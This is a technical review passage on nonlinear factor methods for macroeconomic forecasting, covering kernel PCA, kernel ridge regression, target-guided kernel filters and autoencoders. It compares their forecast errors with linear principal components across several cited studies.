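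The quadratic methods did badly. At 12 months, the mean squared error of quadratic principal components was 1.3 to 2.4 times the benchmark's, and that of the quadratic kernel was 1.3 to 2.6 times. Squared factors did about as poorly at 12 months, but at 24 months their mean squared error was 19 to 386 times the benchmark's, with the highest ratio for employment. If a single forecast caused all the excess error for employment, it missed by about 480 times the benchmark's typical error.

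To choose γ for the kernel models, Kutateladze tried a grid of values at each date, forecast the latest five available observations with each, and kept the one with the smallest average error. Five consecutive months usually fall in one phase of the business cycle, so the choice must have been noisy. The noise does not bias the comparison towards kernels, because he never used the month being forecast to choose γ. If anything, it made the kernel models look worse than they would with a well-chosen γ. He does not report the values he chose, and if most were close to zero, the winning factors were nearly linear.

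### What else could explain the gain

The two kernels that forecast best are bounded, unlike the quadratic methods that did worse. An RBF similarity never exceeds 1, however extreme the month's values. Suppose a panel has 128 standardised series, γ is 1/256, and in one crisis month out of 120 the squared values average 10 instead of 1. In linear PCA, that month carries ten times the weight of an ordinary month. Under the RBF kernel, if the months are otherwise unrelated, it carries only about twice the weight after centring. Kutateladze's description of the data mentions no removal of outliers, so some of the gain may come from damping them. Damping is nonlinear, but a forecaster could get much of the same protection by capping extreme values before running linear PCA.

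The benchmark may also be overfitted. For forecasts two years ahead, a window of 96 months is used to estimate up to 25 coefficients, which cover six lags of each of three factors, six lags of the target and an intercept. BIC will usually select fewer, but it assumes uncorrelated errors. The errors of long-horizon forecasts are correlated from month to month, so BIC can still select too many. Bounded factors cannot take extreme values, which limits the forecast errors caused by badly estimated coefficients.

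Third, kernel forecasts may do well at long horizons by staying close to the historical average. We cannot rule this out from Kutateladze's ratios, which compare every method only with linear factors. Jat and Padha (2024), in *Kernel Three Pass Regression Filter*, compare RBF kernel factors with the historical average on a different dataset, the quarterly panel FRED-QD. They report out-of-sample R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the method's squared error to that of the historical average. A negative value means the historical average was more accurate.

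For the GDP deflator six quarters ahead, the R² was −0.41 with linear factors and 0.00 with kernel factors. The kernel forecast's error relative to the linear forecast's was therefore 0.71, a larger gain than any in Kutateladze's results, but the kernel forecast was no better than the historical average.

The advantage of kernel factors at long horizons extends beyond one series. Jat and Padha report results for 15 distinct targets, not counting industrial production, whose figures duplicate those for investment. Kernel factors beat linear ones for 5 of the 15 targets at one quarter and for 11 at twelve quarters. But 13 of the 15 kernel R² values at twelve quarters lie between −0.07 and 0.14, so the kernel method mostly avoided bad forecasts at that horizon but didn't make good ones.

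To separate these explanations, a forecaster could keep the sigmoid kernel unchanged and improve the linear benchmark in steps, first capping the outliers, then adding a penalty tuned on the same five observations as γ, and finally including the historical average as a competitor. Any remaining advantage for the kernel would be better evidence of nonlinearity. Kutateladze ran none of these variants, but he mentions in a footnote that polynomial kernels of lower and higher degree forecast poorly. After centring, the degree-one kernel is linear PCA, so its relative error should be exactly 1. If it was clearly higher, the models differed in something besides the shape of the kernel.

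### Linear and Gaussian ridge regression side by side

Exterkate and colleagues ran part of this test, but with kernel ridge regression instead of kernel factors. They forecast four measures of US activity 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, over a test period from 1970 to January 2010. One of their kernels was linear, which makes the method an ordinary ridge regression. It had the same penalty and tuning procedure as the Gaussian (RBF) version, so comparing the two isolates what the nonlinear kernel adds to shrinkage. They tuned on all 120 months of each window by leaving out one month at a time, which is much more reliable than tuning on five observations.

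The next table gives mean squared errors divided by the variance of the target, so a value near 1 means the forecast is about as accurate as predicting the target's average.

| Target | Linear factors, 3 months | Linear ridge, 3 months | Gaussian ridge, 3 months | Linear factors, 12 months | Linear ridge, 12 months | Gaussian ridge, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
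| Personal income | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Employment | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Across the four horizons, the Gaussian kernel beat the linear one in 13 of 16 cases, but its mean squared error was only about 2% lower on average. Exterkate and colleagues conclude that nonlinearity improves forecasts beyond what the penalty achieves. Their figures support a small effect, but they do not show whether it comes from economic nonlinearity or from the Gaussian kernel damping outliers, which the linear kernel does not do because it is unbounded.

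Gaussian ridge regression beat linear factors in only 5 of the 16 comparisons. For employment, its error was more than 15% higher than theirs at every horizon. The linear benchmark here had at most four factors and three lags of each, so it had less room to overfit than Kutateladze's benchmark.

The quadratic kernel roughly doubled the error as a source of factors in Kutateladze's test, but in ridge regression it was close to the linear kernel, with 0.67 against 0.68 for industrial production at 12 months. Both methods use the same features. Factors from a quadratic kernel tend to follow the few months with the largest squares, and least squares puts unrestricted coefficients on them, while a ridge penalty shrinks those coefficients. Exterkate and colleagues also replaced any forecast more than five standard deviations from the window's average with that average. They did this in up to 2.8%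 of months for quadratic principal components. For kernel ridge regression, they did it only for personal income at 12 months, in less than 1% of months.

Their simulations show that 120 months can be enough to learn a strong nonlinear relationship. They generated 100 series from two factors that explained 80% of the variance of both the series and the target. When the target switched smoothly between two regimes, the relative error was 0.49 for linear factors and 0.32 for the Gaussian kernel. When the target depended mainly on squared factors, the relative error was 0.98 for linear factors and 0.26 for quadratic principal components. On the real data, quadratic principal components forecast worse than linear factors in almost every case, so the US economy evidently contains no quadratic effect that strong.

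The strongest evidence for kernels in this study comes from combining forecasts. Exterkate and colleagues estimated the best weight for Gaussian ridge regression when averaging it with linear factors. The weights ranged from 0.32 to 0.62 for production, income and sales, and were mostly indistinguishable from zero for employment. Adding the kernel forecasts to a simple average of all the others lowered the error for every target at every horizon. But linear ridge regression got similar weights for production, between 0.41 and 0.56, compared with 0.45 to 0.62 for the Gaussian kernel. Much of the benefit therefore comes from combining a penalised regression with a factor model, which does not require nonlinearity.

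### Whether the factors or the forecasting equation should bend

In *Nonlinear Forecasting Using Large Datasets*, Giovannelli (2012) first replaced linear factors with kernel factors, then replaced the linear forecasting equation with a neural network. He forecast industrial production and consumer prices 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, using 131 series for the United States and 259 for the euro area. Kernel factors improved the forecasts significantly over linear ones, but the neural network only matched the linear equation.

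Judging by the number of parameters, one would expect the opposite, since making the equation nonlinear in a few factors is by far the easier task. One possible reason is that a curve is hard to estimate, and of little use, when the factors stay in a narrow range. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Nonlinear forecasting using a large number of predictors*, Giovannelli (2010) used linear factors as inputs to a neural network to forecast eight monthly US series. The network forecast well mainly before 1984, when US growth and inflation became much steadier, and afterwards was only as accurate as the benchmark. Both experiments predate the pandemic, which ended that stability.

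*A Bayesian Gaussian Process Dynamic Factor Model* (2025) makes each series an unknown smooth function of a few factors and uses a kernel to set how smooth the functions are. Kernel PCA instead computes the factors as functions of the series. Overall, the nonlinear model forecast better than a linear dynamic factor model, and one variant had losses 6% to 14% lower. The linear model allowed the size of shocks to change over time, so better treatment of volatile periods does not fully explain the gain. An additive kernel, which gives each factor its own curve and ignores interactions between factors, did about as well as a more flexible one.

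*Kernel Ridge Regression with Predicted Feature Inputs* has a useful simulation design for studying the link from factors to target. It runs the kernel regression on both the true and the estimated factors, with a linear regression for comparison. This separates the accuracy gained by allowing nonlinearity from the accuracy lost by estimating the factors.

### Factors that take the target into account

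Kernel PCA ranks factors without using the target. Linear PCA has the same weakness, but kernels make it worse because the features contain many more kinds of variation. In the earlier example of a boom, a slump and a calm month, a forecaster who kept only the first kernel factor would have dropped the one that predicted the target.

Jat and Padha's kernel three-pass regression filter is designed to avoid this. It extends a linear method by Kelly and Pruitt and needs a proxy, a variable related only to the factors that matter for the target. The target itself can serve. In principle the method runs three sets of regressions:

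1. Regress every feature on the proxy over time. The slope measures how closely that feature follows the proxy.
2. For each month, regress that month's features on those slopes. The resulting coefficient is the factor's value for the month.
3. Regress the future target on the factor.

Nobody can run the first two passes on features that exist only implicitly, but the algebra again reduces to similarities. With the target as the only proxy, the factor is

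$$F\propto K\,(y-\bar y),$$

where K is the centred similarity matrix and y holds the target values matched with each month. A month gets a high value if it resembles months that preceded high values of the target. For the three dates, this gives 0.17, 0.17 and −0.34, which is the useful second kernel factor, found at once. If one factor is not enough, the part of the target that the first forecast missed becomes the next proxy.

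The formula is also closely related to kernel ridge regression, whose forecast is approximately Ky/λ when the ridge penalty λ is very large. This differs from the formula only in scale, so the filter with one proxy is a very heavily penalised kernel regression in which the third pass restores the scale.

Jat and Padha used each of 176 quarterly US series in turn as the target, with data covering 170 quarters from 1964 to 2007 and rolling windows of about 119 quarters. At horizons of one to four quarters, a simple autoregression was most accurate in 84% of cases and the kernel filter in 13%. At six to twelve quarters, the kernel filter was most accurate in 66%, the autoregression and the linear filter in about 12% each, and kernel PCA in 6%. For GDP eight quarters ahead, the R² was 0.54 for the kernel filter, 0.19 for the linear filter, 0.20 for kernel PCA and 0.13 for linear PCA. On these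 figures, a kernel and guidance from the target each help a little alone and much more together.

Some of the results are too good to accept without replication. The kernel filter's R² for the S&P 500 is 0.78 at twelve quarters, higher than at six. Stock prices are not normally that predictable three years ahead. The main test covers only about fifty quarters, from 1994 to early 2007, which include a single stock market boom and bust, and a method can fit one such episode by luck. Jat and Padha say they found similar results for other periods, including the full sample to 2023.

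The short-horizon scores are high because of how the study made its data stationary. It used the method of Hamilton and colleagues, which keeps only the two-year forecast errors of each series. Most of next quarter's value is then already known, so even an autoregression reaches a score of 0.95 for stock prices one quarter ahead.

The kernel filter's advantage over the linear filter also depends on the proxies. With consumption and investment as proxies for GDP one quarter ahead, the kernel filter had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for the linear filter. With GDP and the money supply as proxies for inflation, both filters had an R² of 0.265.

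Sufficient dimension reduction looks for a few functions of the predictors that preserve all the predictors' information about the target, which is a stricter goal than finding factors that correlate with it. Luo, Han and Yu (2026), in *Supervised Dynamic Dimension Reduction with Deep Neural Network*, extend this idea to time series. They train a separate neural network for each series to forecast the target from that series and its recent past, replace the series with its network's forecasts, and run ordinary PCA on the result. A series with no predictive value produces nearly constant forecasts, so it has little influence on the factors.

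*Supervised Dynamic PCA* (2023), by Gao and Tsay, presents a linear counterpart and applies it to FRED-MD. This method also weights predictors by their ability to forecast the target before extracting factors. Luo and colleagues included it in their comparison on five datasets, among them climate, energy and weather records. With a convolutional network as the forecaster, the linear target-guided factors lowered the root mean squared error by 12% to 29% relative to ordinary PCA. The nonlinear ones lowered it by 14% to 30%, but were better than the linear ones on only two of the five datasets. With a recurrent network, the nonlinear factors were better on three, by 6% to 15%. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the target, and the nonlinear step added a smaller, less consistent gain.

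For a macroeconomic panel, the nonlinear version would require more than a hundred networks, each trained on only perhaps 120 months of data, and Luo and colleagues' proof that the factors converge covers only the linear case. Using the target also adds a risk of overfitting. Factors from ordinary or kernel PCA cannot overfit the target because they never use it, but a target-guided method can build its factors around a chance relationship in a short window.

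## How an autoencoder turns series into factors

A neural network is built from small calculations called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed curve, the activation function. With two inputs and the common activation function tanh, a neuron's output is

$$h=\tanh(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b).$$

The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero (tanh(0.1) = 0.0997) but levels off at 1 and −1. With both weights at 0.5 and no bias, the neuron maps the boom (1, 1), the slump (−1, −1) and the calm month (0, 0) from the kernel example to 0.76, −0.76 and 0. It maps a boom ten times as strong to 1.00. The neuron damps extreme months, as an RBF kernel does, but still separates an extreme boom from an extreme slump, which the RBF factors did not. Other common activation functions are the sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which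 rises from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the inputs and the final output are called hidden. The networks of Chi and colleagues turn about 130 predictors into a single forecast. Without hidden layers, such a network is a linear regression.

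### The narrow layer

An autoencoder has no separate target, because its outputs are estimates of its own inputs. With one hidden layer of r neurons, the equations are

$$f_t=\tanh(Bx_t+b),\qquad \hat x_t=\Lambda f_t+c.$$

The first equation is the encoder, which turns the N series of month t into r factors. The second is the decoder, which tries to rebuild the series from the factors. B holds the encoder's weights, Λ holds the decoder's, and b and c are the biases. The decoder's weights are the loadings. The forecaster chooses all four to minimise the reconstruction loss,

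$$\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t}\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert^2.$$

If r were as large as N, the network could copy its inputs. When r is much smaller, it can reconstruct the series accurately only by using what they have in common. After training, the forecaster discards the decoder and puts $f_t$ into the forecasting equation in place of principal components.

PCA finds its weights with one matrix decomposition, but no such formula exists once the network contains tanh, so training uses gradient descent to search for the weights. Gradient descent starts from random weights, calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the step size. Each step usually uses only part of the sample, called a batch, and one pass through all the batches is called an epoch.

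Hauzenberger and colleagues train for 100 epochs on batches of at least 84 months, the average length of a US business cycle. Their window has 240 months, so each epoch has at most three training steps and the whole training at most 300. An autoencoder also has far more settings for the forecaster to choose than kernel PCA. *Deep Dynamic Factor Models* (Andreini, Izzo and Ricco, 2020) lists them, including the number and width of the layers, the activation function, the batch size, the number of epochs and the learning rate.

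### Without activation functions, the best fit is PCA

Without tanh, the reconstruction is $\hat x_t=\Lambda Bx_t$ for data with mean zero, so every reconstructed month lies in the flat r-dimensional space spanned by the columns of Λ. PCA finds the flat r-dimensional space closest to the data, so the best linear autoencoder has the same loss as PCA.

Gradient descent might still fail to find the PCA space, but not by getting stuck in a worse local minimum. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the PCA space is the only minimum of the loss, apart from equivalent versions of the same solution. Every other point where the slope is zero is a saddle point, from which the loss still falls in some direction. With ten series and two factors, for example, one of the 45 possible pairs of eigenvectors gives the minimum and the other 44 give saddle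 points. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved that every local minimum of a linear network of any depth and width is global, although deeper networks can have very flat saddle points.

For any invertible r × r matrix Q, the encoder QB and the decoder ΛQ⁻¹ give the same reconstruction as B and Λ. A linear autoencoder therefore finds the same space as PCA, but its factors can be any invertible linear mixture of the principal components.

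The simplest case has one standardised series and one factor, with encoder weight w and decoder weight v. The loss is $(1-vw)^2$, and every pair with vw = 1 makes it zero. Gradient descent with small steps ends at a different pair depending on where it starts:

| Starting weights (w, v) | Final weights (w, v) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | x |
| 2, 0.1 | 2.06, 0.49 | 2.06x |
| −0.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 | −x |

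A penalty on the size of the weights removes most of this freedom. If the loss includes the term $0.1(w^2+v^2)$, the only solutions left are w = v = 0.95 and w = v = −0.95. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved the general version in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*. With such a penalty, the decoder's weights are the transpose of the encoder's, the only freedom left is rotation and reflection, and a forecaster can calculate the principal directions from the decoder. However, the factors lose any direction in which the data vary by less than the penalty.

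A linear autoencoder is unnecessary for forecasting inflation because PCA finds the same space faster and without a search. Any advantage an autoencoder has over PCA must come from its nonlinear activation functions.

### What the activation functions add

With a single hidden layer, each factor is an S-shaped function of one weighted sum of the series. It can damp extremes, but it cannot assign one value to both booms and slumps and another to calm months. It also cannot make the reconstruction more accurate than PCA's, because the decoder is still linear. The reconstructed months therefore lie in a flat r-dimensional space, and PCA already finds the flat space closest to the sample.

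The network can get arbitrarily close to PCA if the encoder's weights are tiny, which keeps tanh in its nearly linear range, and the decoder's weights are correspondingly large. Complete training would therefore move this network towards PCA. If its factors differ from principal components by more than a remixing, training stopped early, ended in a poor solution or included a penalty.

The factors can still be useful, because a set of factors that reconstructs the panel less well can forecast better. Japkowicz, Hanson and Gluck argue in *Nonlinear Autoencoding is not Equivalent to PCA* that autoencoders with nonlinear hidden layers behave differently from PCA and can outperform it in classification. A linear network reconstructs every point in its flat space equally well, while a nonlinear one can reconstruct points well around several separate clusters and badly between them.

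Adding hidden layers on either side of the narrow one makes a larger difference. Kramer (1991) introduced this design in *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis Using Autoassociative Neural Networks*. By today's standard count, it has five layers: inputs, a hidden layer, the factors, another hidden layer and outputs.

Suppose output growth is 1 in a boom, −1 in a slump and 0 in a calm month, while a volatility index is high in the boom and the slump and low in the calm month. The two series are uncorrelated, so after standardisation a single principal component explains only half their variance. One factor is enough to reproduce both series if the decoder has a hidden layer. Let the factor f be output growth, and let the decoder's two hidden neurons be tanh(f + 1) and tanh(f − 1).

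| Month | f | tanh(f + 1) | tanh(f − 1) | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 1 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Calm | 0 | 0.76 | −0.76 | 0.00 | 1.52 |
| Slump | −1 | 0.00 | −0.96 | −0.96 | 0.96 |

Rescaling the sum reproduces output growth, and rescaling the difference and reversing its sign reproduces the volatility index. A hidden layer in the decoder thus lets the reconstruction follow a curve instead of a straight line. The same two neurons in the encoder would produce a factor that takes similar values in booms and slumps, as the second kernel factor did.

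By the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer and enough neurons can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. Andreini and colleagues note that the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Continuity is also a restriction. Malthouse, in *Limitations of Nonlinear PCA as performed with Generic Neural Networks*, shows that because the encoder is continuous, it does not always assign a month to the best point on the curve. If the economy moved in a closed loop from expansion through recession and back, a single factor measuring the phase would have to jump somewhere, which a continuous encoder cannot do.

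Some autoencoders have several encoding layers but a single linear decoding layer. Andreini and colleagues use this asymmetric design for macroeconomic data because it has ordinary loadings and is as easy to interpret as a linear factor model. Such a network can find factors that PCA misses. But however deep the encoder is, the linear decoder's reconstructions still lie in a flat space, so the network cannot fit the panel better than PCA with the same number of factors.

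### 76,158 parameters and 240 months

Hauzenberger and colleagues use 104 series, each with 12 lags (the current month and the eleven before it), giving 1,248 inputs, and extract up to 30 factors. An autoencoder of this size with one hidden layer and a mirror-image decoder has the following number of parameters:

| Part of the network | Weights | Biases |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 1,248 × 30 = 37,440 | 30 |
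| Decoder | 30 × 1,248 = 37,440 | 1,248 |
| Total | 74,880 | 1,278 |

The network has 76,158 parameters. The 240-month window and the eleven earlier months needed for the lags contain about 26,000 distinct values (251 × 104), so the network has roughly three parameters per value. Hauzenberger and colleagues also try three, five and eight hidden layers. If an encoder narrows in three equal steps, to 842, 436 and then 30 neurons, and the decoder mirrors it, the network has about 2.9 million parameters.

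Having more parameters than distinct data values does not by itself make a method fail. PCA with 30 components on the same inputs has 37,440 loadings, which is also more than the number of distinct values, and it works. A linear autoencoder of the same size has all 76,158 parameters, and its best fit is the same as PCA's. Whether a method works depends on how tightly it restricts the functions its parameters can produce and how reliably the fitting procedure finds the same answer. The linear autoencoder can only fit a flat space, while a network with hidden layers on both sides of the factors can bend that space to pass close to individual months, which is one reason such networks need larger samples.

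### Why two runs give different factors

An autoencoder trained twice on the same data usually gives different factors, because each run starts from different random weights and may process the batches in a different order. PCA gives the same factors each time, apart from their signs.

Some of the differences are harmless. In the one-layer network above, the 30 factors can appear in any order, and each can change sign if its decoder weights do too. This alone gives more than 10⁴¹ sets of weights with identical reconstructions. In designs where the factor layer has no activation function, the factors can also be multiplied by any invertible matrix, because the first decoding layer can undo the multiplication. Luo, Paige and Griffin (2025), in *Time-varying Factor Augmented Vector Autoregression with Grouped Sparse Autoencoder*, give this as their first example of why an autoencoder's factors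 are not unique. Their second example is a decoder that produces the same reconstruction from different factor values, which can happen with ReLU because it turns every negative number into zero.

As with principal components, an ordinary regression on the factors offsets reordering, sign changes and linear mixing. In two common situations, however, changes to the factors can still affect the forecasts. The first is when the forecasting equation includes a penalty. Hauzenberger and colleagues shrink the regression coefficients towards zero, and how much this harms the forecasts depends on whether the useful information is in one factor or spread over ten. The second is when the decoder is flexible enough to undo a nonlinear change. If f is a good factor, f³ can be equally good for reconstruction, because a decoder with hidden layers can approximately recover f from f³. The reconstruction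 loss therefore doesn't determine which of the two the autoencoder learns, but the choice matters in a linear forecasting equation. If f doubles, its predicted effect doubles when the equation uses f and grows eightfold when it uses f³.

Runs can also end with different losses. The proofs that rule out poor local minima cover only linear networks. With nonlinear activation functions, gradient descent may stop at a poor local minimum or barely move at all. For example, when a neuron's weighted sum is 5, the slope of tanh is about 0.0002, so small changes in that neuron's weights have almost no effect on the loss, and gradient descent barely adjusts them.

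Training can fail even in linear networks when the series are short. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) studies networks with tied weights, in which the decoder reuses the encoder's weights. If the starting weights are large and the data do not vary at all in some directions, training can get trapped in those directions and never reach the PCA space. This happens because weights in those directions do nothing in the encoder but add errors in the decoder as soon as the factor starts to move. A panel with 1,248 inputs and 240 months has at least 1,009 such directions. Small starting weights or separate encoder and decoder weights reduce the risk.

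The trained factors can also overlap. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, but the reconstruction loss does not stop two neurons from following almost the same movement. Hauzenberger and colleagues examined a one-layer autoencoder with 30 factors and found that several had very similar correlations with the original series, mostly with housing permits and housing starts. A few followed financial markets instead, and factor 9 closely tracked credit and term spreads. Baldi and Hornik explained a similar pattern in early experiments, where the work seemed evenly divided among the hidden neurons. They argued that gradient descent does not favor the solution in which each neuron matches one principal component, so the matrix that mixes the components across neurons should look random.

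A forecaster who retrains the network every month faces the same problem over time. Factor 9 might track credit spreads in the March estimate and housing in the April one, although only one month of data has changed. The forecast can still be sound if the forecaster recalculates the factors for the whole window and re-estimates the forecasting equation on them. It would be a mistake to reuse last month's coefficients or to join factor values from successive estimates into one series. Starting each month's training from the previous month's weights should make the factors more stable, but it can also preserve a poor solution. If two runs on the same data give noticeably different forecasts, part of the measured difference between an autoencoder and PCA is due to the random start, and forecasters cannot tell from a single run how large that part is. They can average over several runs, but this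 takes more computing.

### A low reconstruction loss is not the aim

Like PCA and kernel PCA, an autoencoder extracts factors without using the target. Its reconstruction loss gives every input equal weight, so in a panel of 104 standardised series, two that matter greatly for inflation account for less than 2% of the loss. The autoencoder can therefore achieve a low loss even if its factors don't capture those two series.

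The loss also makes autoencoders miss some of what kernel PCA picks up, because they have to reproduce only the original series, not their transformed features. In the original three-date example, an autoencoder would not need the second kernel factor, because the two series were identical and their sum already reconstructs both perfectly. An autoencoder needs a measure of turbulence only if some series in the panel, such as a volatility index, move with turbulence.

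*A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which the loss is misleading. The artificial data have two hidden factors. The first is visible in the correlations between series. The second is uncorrelated with the first but depends on it. In the main example, the second factor is high when the first is far from zero in either direction, and low otherwise. PCA finds only the first factor. An autoencoder with a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron finds both, given enough independent observations, but it needs more than PCA needs to find the first.

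The linear autoencoder nevertheless had the lower reconstruction error on both the training data and new data. It classified observations by the second factor no better than chance, while the ReLU and sigmoid networks did clearly better. ReLU had a higher reconstruction error than ELU, a similar but smoother function, but classified better in large samples. A forecaster who picks the activation function or the number of layers by reconstruction error can therefore pick the wrong one. Picking by forecast error avoids this problem but relies on a short record of past forecasts.

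The tanh network missed the second factor in this example because tanh is symmetric, with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Hauzenberger and colleagues and Andreini and colleagues both use tanh, but the result may not carry over to their networks because Conde Mendes and colleagues study a neuron without biases. A sigmoid is a tanh rescaled and shifted up by one half, so a network with biases can turn one into the other.

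### Variational and sparse autoencoders

In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each factor instead of a single value. The decoder receives a random draw from that normal distribution and has to reconstruct the month from it. For each factor and month, the loss includes the penalty

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+s^2-1-\ln s^2\right),$$

which is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, that is, when the factor carries no information about the month. Factors therefore have to earn their place by improving the reconstruction. The random draws also force the decoder to give similar results for similar factor values, which makes it harder to memorise single months. The penalty does not make the factors unique in general, because a set of independent standard normal variables has the same distribution after any rotation.

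Sparse autoencoders add a penalty that sets many values or weights to zero or close to zero. One version penalises the sum of the absolute factor values, so that only a few factors are active in any month. Another makes the links from factors to series sparse, and Luo, Paige and Griffin adapt this version to macroeconomic data. They cite earlier work by Klieber in which almost every factor mattered for almost every category of series, with both PCA and an autoencoder, which made it hard to say what any factor represented.

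The grouped sparse autoencoder sorts the series into economic categories. Before decoding, it multiplies each factor by a number specific to the category, and a prior distribution pushes most of these numbers towards zero. All series in a category share the same numbers, so the model has to estimate one number per factor and category instead of one per factor and series. If the forecaster knows that certain categories depend on one factor each, the factors are unique up to a separate transformation of each one. A factor tied to prices then can't be swapped or mixed with one tied to housing, but f³ could still replace f unless the design of the decoder rules this out.

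## What autoencoder factors have achieved in forecasting tests

A low reconstruction loss does not guarantee useful factors, so autoencoders need to be judged by forecasting tests. The most favourable result comes from Hauzenberger and colleagues, who forecast US consumer price inflation one month and one quarter ahead. They used 105 series from FRED-MD, in the version available at the time of each forecast, so no method could benefit from later revisions. Each estimation window held 240 months, and the first ran from 1980 to 1999. They scored the forecasts for January 2002 to December 2019, a period of 216 months with one long recession.

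The target was the change in inflation, defined as price growth over the coming month or quarter minus growth in the latest month. Every forecasting equation contained twelve lags of the target, and most added 5, 15 or 30 factors. Each set of factors was used in four versions of the equation, which combined either constant or time-varying coefficients with one of two priors (Bayesian penalties) that pulled the coefficients towards zero. The benchmark was an autoregression with constant coefficients. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to this benchmark, with the range over the four versions.

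| Factors | Number | One month ahead | One quarter ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 1 hidden layer | 5 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.89 |
| Autoencoder, 1 hidden layer | 15 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Autoencoder, 1 hidden layer | 30 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Autoencoder, 3 hidden layers | 30 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Autoencoder, 5 hidden layers | 30 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Autoencoder, 8 hidden layers | 30 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.89–0.90 |
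| Linear components | 5 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.90 |
| Linear components | 30 | 0.97–1.02 | 0.87–0.88 |
| Gaussian kernel over series | 30 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.88 |
| Squared components | 5 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.76–0.81 |
| Squared components | 30 | 0.95–1.02 | 0.86–0.88 |

One month ahead, forecasts using 30 factors from the one-layer autoencoder had a root mean squared error 16% to 19% lower than forecasts using linear components in the same equation. Kutateladze found no gain from kernel factors at this horizon. The probability forecasts also improved. In the best version, the log predictive likelihood was 38 higher than the autoregression's over the whole test, so the density at the actual inflation rate was typically about 19% higher.

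Nonlinearity alone did not produce this gain. Hauzenberger and colleagues also tried three methods for finding a curved surface by preserving the distances between neighbouring points (diffusion maps, locally linear embeddings and isometric feature mapping). The relative errors of these methods one month ahead were between 0.97 and 1.03, no better than those of linear components. The Gaussian kernel over series also only matched linear components.

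One quarter ahead, the autoregression with constant coefficients was an easy benchmark to beat. Letting its coefficients drift, without adding any factors, lowered its relative error to 0.89, about the same as with linear components. The autoencoder with 30 factors was only 2% to 5% more accurate than 30 linear components. Squared components were best at this horizon, but only with five factors. Kutateladze, by contrast, found that adding squares to the panel made forecasts much worse.

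### The jump from 29 to 30 factors

Hauzenberger and colleagues also varied the number of factors in the one-layer autoencoder in steps of one. The accuracy of one-month-ahead forecasts improved unevenly, rising sharply between about 17 and 26 factors and again from 29 to 30.

Adding a thirtieth principal component leaves the other 29 unchanged and explains very little of the panel's variance, so it should rarely change the forecasts much. An autoencoder with 30 neurons is a new network with new starting weights, and all its factors can differ from those of the 29-neuron network. A jump in performance between 29 and 30 neurons suggests that accuracy depends partly on which solution the training reaches.

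Luck could explain more of the result if the network started from the same random weights each time it was trained. A rolling window requires new training for every forecast. If the starting weights differed each time, good and bad draws would largely average out over 216 months. But programmers often reset the random number generator to the same seed to make results reproducible. The 30-neuron network would then start from the same weights every month, and one lucky draw could help throughout the test. The published tables give one figure per setting, with no spread across seeds. Repeating the exercise with twenty seeds would show whether luck explains the result.

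The networks with three and five hidden layers partly ease this worry. They have different shapes and so different starting weights, yet with 30 factors they also beat linear components by at least 10% one month ahead. The study's online appendix reports a less reassuring check, in which the factors were extracted separately from slow-moving series, such as employment and prices, and fast-moving ones, such as interest rates and share prices. The one-layer network with 30 factors kept most of its advantage, with relative errors of 0.81 to 0.87, but the errors rose to between 0.93 and 0.95 with three layers and between 0.90 and 0.94 with five.

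The same change nearly removed the advantage of squared components over linear ones. One quarter ahead, the relative error of squared components with five factors rose from 0.76–0.81 to 0.86–0.88, close to the 0.87–0.90 of linear components. A strong nonlinear relationship between the panel and inflation should not depend so heavily on whether the forecaster extracts factors from the whole panel or from two parts of it.

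### Where the autoencoder's gain might come from

It is surprising that the shallowest network did best, because fully training a one-layer network with a linear decoder would move it towards PCA. Hauzenberger and colleagues note that the usual advice is to add layers as the data become more complex, but that fewer layers worked better in their tests.

The successful factors were individually only weakly correlated with inflation. The average absolute correlation was 0.04 for the 30 autoencoder factors and 0.11 for 30 linear components, and the highest for any single factor was 0.16 for the autoencoder and 0.26 for linear components. The gain must therefore come from combining many weakly correlated factors. Replacing the factors with the five series most correlated with them raised the relative error back to 0.98–0.99, so a few observed series were not an adequate substitute.

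An equation with 30 factors and twelve lags has at least 42 coefficients to estimate from 240 months of data, although the priors restrain them. It seems to have fitted the past too closely. Hauzenberger and colleagues divided each forecast error by the size the model predicted. The variance of these scaled errors should be 1, but it was 1.29 to 1.34 for the autoencoder with 30 factors, compared with 1.17 to 1.19 for the autoregressions and 1.03 to 1.07 for five squared components. The autoencoder's errors were therefore about 15% larger than its forecasts implied, although still smaller than those of its rivals. A central bank that used it to estimate a range of likely inflation rates would get too narrow a range.

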